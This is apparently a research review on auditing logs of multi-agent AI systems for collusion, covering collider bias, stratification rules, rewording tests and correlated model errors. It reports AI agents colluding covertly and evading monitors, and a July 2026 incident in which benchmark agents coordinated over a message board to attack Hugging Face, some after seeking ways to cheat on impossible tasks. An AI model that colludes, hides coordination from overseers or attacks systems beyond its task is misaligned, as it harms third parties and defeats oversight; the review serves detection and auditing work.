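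Models whose messages became more suspicious did not tend to be the ones whose coalitions gained more (the correlation between the two changes was −0.24, not statistically significant). An auditor relying on messages would therefore suspect different models from one relying on actions.

This design keeps every run, whatever its outcome. The best possible score depends on the task and its seed, which the researchers fix before any agent acts, and they choose at random which agents get the channel. Sorting the runs by regret afterwards would reintroduce collider bias, because every agent's choices affect the regret.

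Nakamura and colleagues selected GPT-4.1-mini for a longer test because it had shown a large advantage in the first ten seeds. Across 50 seeds, the average increase was 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. If the 50 include the original ten, the high early result that led to the model's selection also raises the final average. The researchers describe the finding as exploratory, which seems right.

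Their results give another reason not to look for collusion only in runs that went badly. In a simulated hospital, the researchers told some coalitions to enrich themselves without harming the overall result. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, while the team's regret stayed about as low as an honest team's, so an auditor who read only the failed runs would have missed them.

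Few deployed systems allow this kind of audit. It requires an objective that someone can write down and compute, and Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows which agents to treat as the coalition. They cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having a second channel.

### Changing the message instead of sorting the runs

An auditor can also intervene. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, proposes a test of whether two agents share a private understanding that affects how one responds to the other's messages. It works on stored logs:

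1. Choose a random turn in which the suspected partner received a message from the other agent, and retrieve the exact prompt.
2. Reword the message without changing its meaning.
3. Give the partner's model both versions several times and record its actions.
4. Do the same with an outsider in the partner's seat. This is a fresh copy of the same model with the same role and public history, but without the partner's private instructions and notes.
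5. Compare how much the rewording changes the actions of each.

An ordinary listener responds to a message's meaning, so rewording the message should make little difference. If rewording changes the partner's actions but not the outsider's, the partner must have been responding to something the outsider could not use.

Denamganaï tested this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. The measure of change is 0 if both versions lead to the same mix of actions and 1 if the mixes don't overlap. When the pair had a private understanding, the partner's change exceeded the outsider's by 0.48 to 0.59. In the three kinds of market without such an understanding, the difference was between −0.10 and −0.01. A language model that read all the sellers' messages did much worse. It flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody colluded, because the honest sellers talked openly about price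 floors.

The auditor does not need to know whether prices rose or a monitor raised a flag. Because the auditor chooses the wording, nothing the agents did earlier can have caused both the wording and the response.

By the same reasoning, the test should avoid collider bias even on logs kept because of an incident, provided the auditor generates new replies to both versions, as Denamganaï does. Comparing a new reply with the logged one would reintroduce the bias, because an action that led to an incident is likely to be unusual for that agent. The auditor still couldn't tell from incident logs how common private understandings are.

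The test does not detect agents that cooperate only because they share a reward, or private understandings that depend on what a message means. It also requires the auditor to be able to run the partner's model again. The most common reply to an unchanged prompt matched the logged action in 84% of turns in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. The experiment used one model and a scripted speaker. The colluders did not know about the test, so the test may do worse against agents that expect it.

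### Datasets made up of failures

A larger body of research on multi-agent logs is about identifying which agent caused a task to fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They kept only systems that failed their tasks. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total deciding which agent made the decisive error in each log, and at which step. An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the task succeed. If a log has several such errors, the earliest counts.

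The dataset is suited to studying what went wrong in a particular run, but even there the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. *DoVer* (2025) reports uncertainty in the final labels too, and argues for testing a suspected error by intervening in the run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead accepts several defensible explanations for the same failure.

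An auditor who sees only failed runs cannot tell how often agents make errors, or whether a given error makes failure more likely. If either agent's error can make the task fail, the two agents' errors will also look negatively correlated among the failures. Blaming each failure on a single agent adds another false pattern, because in a two-agent team one agent is blamed exactly when the other is not, whatever they actually did. Choosing the earliest decisive error also tends to put the blame on agents that act early.

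Collecting more failures does not help with any of this. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses three benchmarks with a total of 2,586 logs, all from failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into types. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find all the broad types, and 2,000 were enough to find 99% of the finest ones. A large collection of failures therefore helps list what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how many of the same things also happen in successful runs.

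Some newer datasets establish causes by experiment but still select runs by outcome. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, whose designers inserted errors into successful runs and kept 12,326 runs that then failed. Inserting the errors gives much firmer grounds for saying which agent was responsible, but the dataset leaves out every run in which the team recovered.

Suppose researchers insert the same error into 100 runs with a reviewing agent and 100 without one, and 20 of the first group and 80 of the second fail. The reviewer evidently prevents most failures. But someone who receives only the 100 failed runs cannot tell whether reviewers help or whether few runs had one. *ReCast* adds 1,044 successful runs from a separate collection because its training data from Who&When Pro contain only failures.

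Unlike failure-only datasets, MAST-Data includes successful runs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks for 14 types of fault. They found failure rates from 41% to 86.7%, and they describe no step that removes successful runs. People checked whether the agents had completed the task in 942 of the runs, so an analyst with those results could compare successes with failures.

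The best-known figures from that study are not based on this comparison. They are 14 percentages, such as 15.7% for repeated steps and 0.85% for withholding information from another agent. They add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the faults found, not the chance that a run contains each fault. A fault could have a large share because it is common in all runs, including successful ones.

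Later work does use successful runs. In a post with IBM researchers, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) separate fatal faults, such as not knowing when to stop, from messy behaviour that can also occur in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also compares the faults in successful and failed runs. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains its method only on 103 successful runs, then uses it to locate errors in failed ones.

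### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies measures whether independent agents appear to collude when an auditor sorts their runs by success. The committee members in Mohsin and Rahman hear each other's arguments, and the agents in Nakamura and colleagues share a public channel, so the agents in neither study are independent. Abrahamsson and colleagues isolated their agents by giving each a private store, but then no episode succeeded, so there were no successful runs to examine.

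In a fairly simple direct experiment, two agents could each write half of a program in separate environments, with no contact. Researchers would record one yes/no action by each agent, such as whether it wrote tests, then join the halves and see whether the program works. For each task, they would run each agent many times and pair the runs at random. Random pairing ensures that the two agents' actions are independent within a task, even if a model update changed how both behaved on a particular day. The researchers would still have to analyse each task separately, because some tasks may prompt both agents to write tests. Agents with the same base model may be especially likely to respond alike, which a bidding experiment in the next section examines.

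As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers find that each agent writes tests half the time on one task. The program works in 90% of cases if both agents write tests, 60% if only one does and 20% if neither does.

| | All pairs | Program works | Program fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write tests | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Only A does | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Only B does | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
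| Neither does | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both the successful and the failed runs, the agents seem to divide the work so that only one of them writes tests. Each result is more than five standard errors from independence.

The experiment would be valuable because nobody knows the success rates of real agents on real tasks, and these rates determine the size of the error. For instance, if the two agents' effects on success multiplied, the successful pairs would show no error. There would be little point in testing the formula itself, because the odds ratios can be calculated from the success rates.

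A second group of agents should receive a shared plan, so researchers can also see whether sorting hides real coordination. In a third group, isolated agents could act twice. Between actions, they would respond to a state that both had affected. This would test whether conditioning on the full history removes the false association in practice.

The researchers should choose the action and define success before the first run, because picking an interesting action after reading the successes would repeat the mistake they want to measure. If the four combinations of actions are about equally common among the successes, about 760 successful pairs would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a false odds ratio of 1.5 at the usual 5% significance level.

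A partial version needs no new runs, because Mohsin and Rahman have published all their episodes, with labels showing which option each message argues for. Using the attempts with at least two colluders, anyone could calculate the association between two colluders' public arguments, first across all of these attempts and then across only the successful ones. The comparison would show how much sorting by success shifts an association between real agents. It would not give a false-alarm rate, because those colluders did have a plan.

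## What records of deployed agents and live markets show

Unlike experiments with known colluders, records of real incidents and markets have no labels showing who colluded, and someone has usually chosen which records to keep or read before the analysis begins. They also show how strongly honest agents can depend on each other, which matters when an auditor decides what to adjust for.

### How investigators chose transcripts of the Hugging Face attack

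The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues, from the AI evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, visited OpenAI three times to study the attack. The transcripts they worked from changed over the course of those visits.

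For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. To see how much this search had missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some misses, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the messages about the attack.

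For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the message board. It found 1,196, some of them already in the first set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 random messages and found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the likely author of six more. They concluded that agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't quite establish that, since its 95% confidence interval starts at about 94.6%, but the share is clearly higher than the earlier 30%. Many transcripts have gaps, so the set records a little over 90% of the activity.

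The test measures coverage of messages, not agents. An agent that wrote 500 messages was 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that wrote only one, so the final set could be missing more of the agents that wrote few messages than these figures suggest.

The wider set of records also let the investigators correct a mistake. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often on the board, and from the partial records they at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of a central organiser that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

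### What the choice of transcripts leaves intact and what it limits

The evidence of coordination is a set of messages in the logs in which one agent gives another a job and the other accepts, rather than a correlation between agents' actions, which OpenAI's choice of transcripts could have created. One agent sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then began handing out work. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received assignments from the newcomer, directly or through other agents. Some agents ran experiments to help the group even though the experiments were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

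Rates are a different matter, because they depend on which agents go into the denominator.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack, and active during it | 533 | over 90% |
| Used the board at any time that week | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Launched by OpenAI | tens of thousands | about 3.5% or less |

The last figure assumes that OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and that none attacked without using the board. All three shares can be correct because they measure different things. The first is the most relevant to what these agents do when a group they already belong to starts something harmful. The last is closer to the chance that launching one more agent would have added an attacker. None of them shows what the other agents would have done if they had found the board. The count of 700 attackers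 is uncertain because a language model classified the transcripts, and the investigators describe their AI assistants as often unreliable.

Wijk and colleagues don't discuss collider bias, but the general theory suggests that associations among the agents' traits are the least reliable findings an auditor could draw from these transcripts. As with the volunteers discussed earlier, if agents join a channel either because they are stuck or because they explore widely, the two traits will look negatively related among those that join. The investigators report that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible in this way.

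Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI launches 20,000 agents, that 40% have an impossible task, and that a quarter explore their surroundings widely, whatever their task. An agent has a 10% chance of finding the board if it either has an impossible task or explores widely, 12% if both are true, and 0.5% if neither is. About 1,200 agents then end up on the board. Of these, 87% of the agents with a possible task are explorers, compared with 29% of those with an impossible task. At launch, 25% of each group were explorers.

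Comparisons between models have the same weakness. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of the public GPT-5.6 Sol. The search for board users returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. These figures imply that roughly 62% of the research model's board users joined the attack, compared with 29% of Sol's. This suggests that the research model was more prone to join, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret. If an agent needed persistence to find the board, and persistence also made it more likely to attack, then the Sol agents on the board may have been unusually persistent for Sol, and the difference between the models in general would be larger than the difference on the board. It could also be smaller if, for instance, the research model's agents spent longer on the board. A random sample of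 all the launched agents would help show how the models differed in finding the board, but not how agents that never found it would have behaved there.

This limit is stricter in the wiki that Murtuza analysed. Its records leave out every agent that read the shared answers without editing anything.

### Honest bidders whose bids move together

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, studied auctions on Ethereum, a market where nobody has to search for the participants. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that grows one block at a time. Specialist firms called builders assemble possible blocks and bid to have theirs added, and much of this bidding is public. The data cover 24 days, 5,408 auctions and 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. The bidders use automated systems that are not language models.

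A common way to look for cartels is to predict each bidder's bids from public information and check whether two bidders' prediction errors are correlated. In principle, with 20,000 shared auctions, even a correlation as weak as about 0.026 would be too large to attribute to chance, after allowing for the number of pairs tested.

This reasoning fails because honest bidders are not independent. Xu and colleagues calculate that an auditor willing to flag 5% of honest pairs must set the threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, which is 20 to 32 times the threshold needed to rule out chance. More data does not lower this requirement, because a longer record makes the estimate of each pair's correlation more precise without making honest pairs less correlated.

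Part of the reason is that one operator can lawfully bid under several names. One operator in the data had six, and the typical correlation between two names with the same operator was 0.906. Five pairs of names looked very much like cartels, because their correlations were as high as 0.992 and they almost never outbid each other, but both names in each pair belonged to the same operator.

The threshold is 0.81 after removing pairs known to share an operator. To reach 0.50, Xu and colleagues also removed pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same moment, assuming that these shared infrastructure. They acknowledge that 0.50 is too low if some of those pairs were competitors. It could also be too high, because their "honest" group consists of pairs that are either lawful or unexplained, and nobody has shown that the unexplained ones are innocent. If some of them were colluding, honest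 bidders may be less correlated than the study suggests.

Xu and colleagues also tried to remove common influences statistically, without identifying them. They subtracted the five strongest patterns shared across bidders, which accounted for 86% of the variation. The 95th percentile of correlations between pairs was still 0.825, while the value expected from chance alone rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The adjustment made the screen less sensitive, and honest pairs still did not look independent.

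They also prove that bidders can coordinate profitably while each one's own bids look competitive, so tests that examine one bidder at a time, including some that measure regret, can miss the coordination. They suggest that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to separate cartels from lawful shared operation. On one day, grouping 40 bidding names into 23 operators more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration. Counting operators seems sensible for a market, where concentration is itself a concern. It helps less in an audit of one company's agents, because the auditor already knows who runs them and wants to know whether the agents conspired.

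### Shared auctions and winning bids

The auction data involve two kinds of selection, and Xu and colleagues handled one of them well. Estimating a pair's correlation reliably requires many shared auctions. The top 5% of pairs had correlations above 0.829 when the minimum was 100 shared auctions, and above 0.909 when it was 1,000. This increase alone does not show that longer records reveal stronger connections.

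But requiring more shared auctions also changes which pairs are in the analysis. Two builders share an auction only if both choose to bid, so the requirement selects pairs by a result of both builders' choices. Pairs with thousands of shared auctions consist of two very active builders, who may be more alike than the builders in other pairs. Xu and colleagues therefore recalculated the correlations for the 55 pairs with at least 3,000 shared auctions, using fewer auctions.

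| Auctions used per pair | Correlation exceeded by the top 5% of pairs | Same figure if bids were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

With the pairs held fixed, the correlations barely change, while the part that chance could explain shrinks by four-fifths. The dependence between these bidders is therefore real and not a product of short records. The check is less informative about other pairs, since these 55 are the most active 7% of the 741 pairs that 39 bidders can form.

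The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that Xu and colleagues identify a bidder's operator through the blocks it won, so a bidder that never won has no label. Winning is a shared outcome, because it depends on everyone's bids. On the one day with reasonably good labels, they could identify the operators of 24 of the 48 bidders. A longer record, covering more days, had labels for only 9 of its 39 bidders, because it sampled few auctions and rarely contained the details of a winning block.

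This may raise the threshold for honest pairs, because two names run by one operator stay in the "honest" group if either has never won. It also affects a more encouraging result, that bid correlations separate same-operator pairs from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.95. The 24 same-operator pairs behind that figure come from only six operators, so the 95% interval is wide (0.75 to 0.99). All 24 are also pairs of winners. Cartels often include members who bid in order to lose, and the study can't show how well the method would identify them.

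### Language models that bid alike

Since the builders don't use language models, Xu and colleagues ran a separate experiment with agents that do. They made sixty agents by pairing each of twenty models, from nineteen developers, with three prompts. Each agent bid in 200 simulated auctions at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The agents never communicated. The analysis included every bid, whether or not it won, so this comparison doesn't select by outcome.

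The analysts tested whether two agents' bids were still related after adjusting for what both agents could see about the item for sale. The result depended on how thorough the adjustment was. These are the average correlations at a temperature of 0.3.

| What the analysis adjusts for | Same model, different prompts | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the six visible features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
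| All six | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| All six, with curves and combinations | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

After the fullest adjustment, bids from different models were independent, but bids from copies of the same model were still slightly related (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078). A shared base model can therefore act as a common cause even when the agents have different prompts and no contact.

The effect is small and less robust than it appears from the headline figures. With the fullest adjustment, the interval excludes zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3. The estimate was higher at a temperature of 0 (+0.070) but too uncertain to rule out zero, and it was slightly negative at 1.0 and above. Xu and colleagues found a statistically significant decline as temperature rose, so some real effect at low temperatures is likely. The estimate also varied by developer, from +0.17 to −0.05. An auditor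 watching a single pair of agents would need about 2,800 auctions for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.053. A correlation that small is unlikely to cause false accusations in a short audit, but it is likely to cause them on a platform that tests millions of logs.

### When two models make the same mistake

Many of the tasks people give to agents, unlike bidding, have a correct answer, and competent agents agree when they all find it. The correct answer is a third common cause of agreement, besides shared prompts and shared models, so researchers who want to know whether models are alike in more than accuracy often compare only their mistakes.

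*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using hundreds of models. On a set of four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, most of whose questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported 87% for questions about Colombian law.

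Keeping only the questions that both models got wrong sorts them by outcome, but for any one question this sorting does not create the agreement. If two models answer independently, their wrong answers are still independent after the right ones are removed, because learning that the first model was wrong gives no information about the second. This is the case from the earlier formula in which the two effects on selection multiply and the bias disappears.

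Over many questions, however, the filter changes which questions the analyst sees. Suppose a test has 800 plain questions and 200 trick questions, each with four options. Two models answer independently. On plain questions each is right 90% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. On trick questions each is right only 40% of the time, and 80% of its errors fall on one tempting option. The models are then both wrong on about 80 questions, 72 of them trick questions. Although nothing connects the models except the questions, they choose the same wrong answer on 63% of the 80, which is close to what Kim and colleagues found on their four-option questions.

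This doesn't show that trick questions explain the real figure. A trick question can mislead every model, so it can't easily explain why some pairs agree more than others. On the larger question set, Kim and colleagues found that agreement was about seven percentage points higher for models from the same company and eight points higher for models with the same architecture, after accounting for accuracy. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A shared origin seems a much better explanation for that than trick questions.

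A filter that keeps every question *at least one* model got wrong causes a different problem, shown here with the same two invented models.

| Questions included | Odds ratio between the two models' errors |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 3.8 |
| Plain questions only | 1 |
| Trick questions only | 1 |
| At least one model wrong | 0 |

The last row repeats the pattern from the slow-server example. If the first model was right, the second must have been wrong, because otherwise the question would not have been included. In the first row, the analyst has not adjusted for question type, which is a confounder.

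### How accuracy-adjusted measures respond

Researchers have developed measures that compare the agreement between two models with the agreement expected from their accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose one called CAPA. It uses every question, so it involves no sorting by outcome. If two models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, and CAPA subtracts this kind of agreement:

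**CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree.

The two invented models are each right on 80% of the questions overall. They agree on 73%, and the agreement expected by chance under CAPA is 65%, so their score is 0.22 even though they answer every question independently. CAPA corrects for accuracy but not for question difficulty, because its chance calculation assumes that each model's errors are spread evenly across questions and wrong options.

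Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty confounded their main finding, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder. The check supports that trend, but it doesn't show that a score of 0 is the right benchmark for two unconnected models, which an auditor would need to know.

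Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use the riskier filter, keeping cases where at least one model is wrong. They have a good reason for it, since someone who uses one model to check another wants to know how often the second catches the first one's errors. They also avoid the mistake in the last row of the table above, because they calculate how often both models would be wrong after the same filter if their errors were independent. For error rates p and q, this is

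**pq / (p + q − pq)**

With error rates of 20%, the expected rate is 4% without the filter and 11% with it. Comparing the observed rate with 11% accounts for the filter.

Tieman and Markou then use the other 36 models in their study to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. This matters because they found that two models' wrong answers could coincide up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread would imply. But their formula still uses each model's overall error rate, so it again doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. The two invented models are both wrong in 25% of the filtered cases instead of 11%, and their final score would be about 0.1. An auditor could use such scores to compare pairs of models, but shouldn't treat a score as a sign of a connection just because it is above zero.

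The selection in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, is safer. They had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and measured how often both accepted a false one. Restricting the analysis to false statements does no harm, because each statement was true or false before either model read it. The rate at which both accept a false statement is

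**pq + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))**

where p and q are now the models' error rates on false statements and r is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 20%, the models share 4% of errors when r is 0 and 9.8% when r is 0.36.

People often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a checker from a different family of models. In one version of the experiment, this reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly. The first term in the formula doesn't depend on the correlation, so a checker's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence.

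In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, over a hundred of which came from agents running on the same model. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. If the reader and the agent share a blind spot, a second reading by the same model is unlikely to reveal it.

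### What it costs not to adjust

Auditors who try to avoid collider bias by never stratifying can also find false signs of collusion. In the invented test, leaving the runs unstratified gives an odds ratio of 3.8 between two unconnected models. In the bidding experiment, adjusting for only two of the six visible features doubles the apparent connection between copies of the same model. It also creates a faint connection between models from different developers, which disappears when the analysis includes the other four features.

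Dependence without collusion can be much stronger than this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By its estimate, the nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. An auditor who expected independence could easily infer collusion from this pattern, although shared training and difficult items are enough to explain it.

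*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three different companies. Xu and colleagues contrast this with their bidding result and suggest that forecasters resemble each other because they all approach the same truth. The correlation may also have a simpler cause. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, all forecasters' errors on an event include the same outcome. Suppose each event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters pick forecasts independently at random, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, even though their forecasts are uncorrelated. Comparing the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect without introducing collider bias, as long as the forecasts could not influence the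 events.

The adjustments that work in these examples use things settled before the agents acted, such as the features of an item for sale or the type of question. Adjusting for difficulty is riskier when the analyst has to infer it from the agents' own results. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether similar reasoning in two languages was a sign of a correct answer, using models that answered the same questions in several languages. To compare questions of equal difficulty, it grouped them by the number of languages in which the model had been right. But that number included the two answers being compared, so the adjustment removed part of the effect it was meant to isolate. The paper therefore treats the adjusted result as a lower bound.

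Measuring difficulty from other models' answers, as Tieman and Markou do for tempting wrong options, avoids this circularity. It also removes the effect of any misconception that all the models share. This helps an auditor who suspects two particular agents of colluding, since a mistake common to every model is no evidence against those two, but an auditor worried that all the models will fail at once needs to keep that effect in.

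## Rules for choosing which log variables to stratify by

An auditor has to adjust for shared causes of the agents' actions, such as the task, without adjusting for shared effects, such as success. Statisticians have developed rules for telling the two apart, mostly for studies of medical treatments. The agent examples below apply those rules by analogy and use invented numbers.

### Fix the question and the moment first

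Suppose two coding agents, A and B, work on the same project. In each of two rounds, both decide at the same moment whether to skip the tests. To settle what to adjust for, the auditor needs a more specific question than "Do the agents coordinate?" One that works is "Did anything outside the logged channels link their second decisions?", because it specifies the actions, the moment and the kind of link that counts.

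The time of measurement matters because one variable can be an effect of an early decision and a cause of a later one, as the CD4 counts were. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, describes this problem in a study of exercise and heart disease. If researchers measure exercise and body mass index at the same time, they can't tell whether body mass index is a confounder or a step between exercise and heart disease. VanderWeele suggests using body mass index from an earlier wave of the study, before the exercise in question.

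The auditor should then draw the causal graph and write a time beside each variable. Causes come before their effects, so if every variable has a different time, the times rule out half of the possible arrows. The auditor has to judge which of the remaining arrows to draw. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, point out that leaving an arrow out is as much an assumption as drawing one, and that data alone cannot prove these assumptions.

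Timestamps can mislead about whether a variable was fixed before the agents started. For example, a field called "task difficulty" is partly a result of what the agents did if the platform recalculates it every night from the share of runs that succeeded, even though it looks like a property of the task.

### Two criteria for what to adjust for

An auditor who trusts the whole graph can use the *back-door criterion*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1993. Zhao (2023), in *Confounder selection*, states it in two parts. To estimate the effect of X on Y, it is enough to adjust for a set of variables that

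1. contains nothing that X affects, directly or indirectly, and
2. blocks every back-door path from X to Y, meaning every path that begins with an arrow into X.

Adjusting for a common cause or for the middle variable in a chain blocks the path through that variable. A collider blocks the path through it unless we adjust for the collider or one of its consequences.

In an audit, neither agent's action is the "treatment", and the auditor doesn't know who might have influenced whom, so the auditor should apply the criterion twice, once with each agent's action as X. The most important rule that follows is not to stratify by anything that either agent's action could have changed, directly or indirectly.

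Epidemiologists want to block every back-door path, but an auditor should block only those that don't come from collusion. A secret plan between agents also creates a back-door path, and blocking it would remove the evidence the auditor is looking for.

Few auditors will know the whole graph. *A new criterion for confounder selection* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2011) proposes the *disjunctive cause criterion*, which requires less knowledge. The investigator adjusts for every variable that precedes the treatment and is a cause of the treatment, the outcome, or both. In an audit, this means adjusting for anything that came before the two decisions and influenced at least one of them. If any subset of the candidate variables is enough to remove confounding, the set chosen this way is too.

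Adjusting only for common causes can leave out a useful variable. Suppose an unlogged company policy influences agent A directly and influences agent B only through a checklist that the log records. The checklist is not a common cause because it affects only B, but adjusting for it still blocks the path between the agents through the policy.

The guarantee does not cover cases where no subset of the logged variables is enough. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* warns that confounding will often remain in observational data even after this adjustment. VanderWeele therefore adds that investigators should also adjust for a good stand-in for an unmeasured common cause. He would also have them leave out any variable known to affect the treatment but related to the outcome only through it, such as a random seed that only agent A uses. Adjusting for the seed removes harmless variation in A's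 decisions, so a hidden common cause accounts for a larger share of what remains, and the bias can grow.

### Ten log variables and what to do with each

The table applies both criteria to the coding agents. The question is whether anything outside the logged channels linked their second decisions.

| Variable | Back-door | Disjunctive cause | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and shared instructions | Include | Include | Stratify: they influence both agents |
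| Base model and version of each agent | Include | Include | Stratify: one update can change both agents |
| A's own random seed | Not needed | Include, but VanderWeele's amendment removes it | Leave out: it influences only A |
| Risk label set before the start, which neither agent sees | Not needed | Exclude | Leave out: it may be a collider |
| Both agents' first decisions | Include | Include | Stratify: they carry information about each agent's habits |
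| State of the build after round one | Include | Include | Stratify, but only together with the first decisions |
| Messages before the second decisions | Include | Include | Stratify for this question only |
| Computing time after the second decisions | Exclude | Exclude | Leave out: skipping tests reduces it |
| Task success | Exclude | Exclude | Leave out: both decisions affect it |
| Incident flag | Exclude | Exclude | Leave out: it is a consequence of the harm |

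An auditor looking for a hidden channel should stratify by the agents' visible messages, but should not do so when testing whether the agents coordinated at all, because they may have coordinated through those messages.

Stratifying by the instructions assumes that the instructions don't themselves coordinate misconduct. Suppose that in half of all episodes an operator secretly tells both agents to skip the tests. Each agent then skips them 90% of the time, compared with 10% otherwise. The odds ratio between one agent skipping and the other skipping is about 21 over all episodes, but 1 among episodes with the same instructions, because each agent responds only to its own copy. The auditor should read the instructions before stratifying by them, and perhaps group episodes only by the part that describes the task.

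An auditor can also misapply the rule against stratifying by consequences by excluding a variable that came before the decisions under study. The build after round one is a consequence of the agents' earlier actions, but it came before their second decisions and may have influenced both agents. If a broken build leads each agent to skip the tests, failing to stratify by the build's state creates a false sign of coordination.

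### Later rounds need the whole history

For any round after the first, the auditor should condition on everything both agents did and saw up to that moment. Given that history, agents that do not coordinate act independently if their private traits were independent at the start and the log is complete, as proved earlier. A summary such as "the build was broken" is generally not enough.

Few long episodes share an exact history. For studies that survey the same people repeatedly, VanderWeele advises adjusting for the variables measured in the survey just before the action and for the earlier level of the action itself. The equivalent compromise for agents would be to adjust for the latest state and each agent's own previous decision.

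This shortcut assumes that older events matter only through recent ones. It fails if, for example, each agent tends to repeat its decision from a week earlier and the current state depends on both of those earlier decisions. Adjusting for the state and for yesterday's decisions would then make the agents' week-old decisions correlated, and therefore today's as well, even if the agents didn't coordinate.

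### Score early and report both results

Auditors should score transcripts before the outcome exists, or at least before the scorer learns it. Otherwise the outcome can affect the score. A scorer who knows that a run ended in a data leak may read an ordinary message as a signal.

The statistician Donald Rubin argues for a similar separation. Rubin (2001) points out that researchers can try many ways of making two groups comparable without biasing the estimated effect, as long as they use only background variables and not outcomes. Rubin (2008) argues that observational studies need this separation to approximate randomised experiments.

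An auditor choosing which variables to stratify by should not see the association between the agents' actions or the outcome of the task. Suppose two agents are independent and an auditor tries twenty unrelated groupings of the episodes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Choosing the groups in advance avoids this.

Scoring a log before reading how the run ended works only if the scorer can't guess the outcome. An agent may hint at it by writing "this will never pass review" halfway through. Early scoring also doesn't help if someone chose the logs because those runs had failed.

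The auditor should report the unstratified result beside the stratified one. If they differ, readers can see that the conclusion depends on the causal graph and can examine the assumptions. But VanderWeele notes that an odds ratio can change after adjustment even in a randomised trial, so the difference does not measure confounding.

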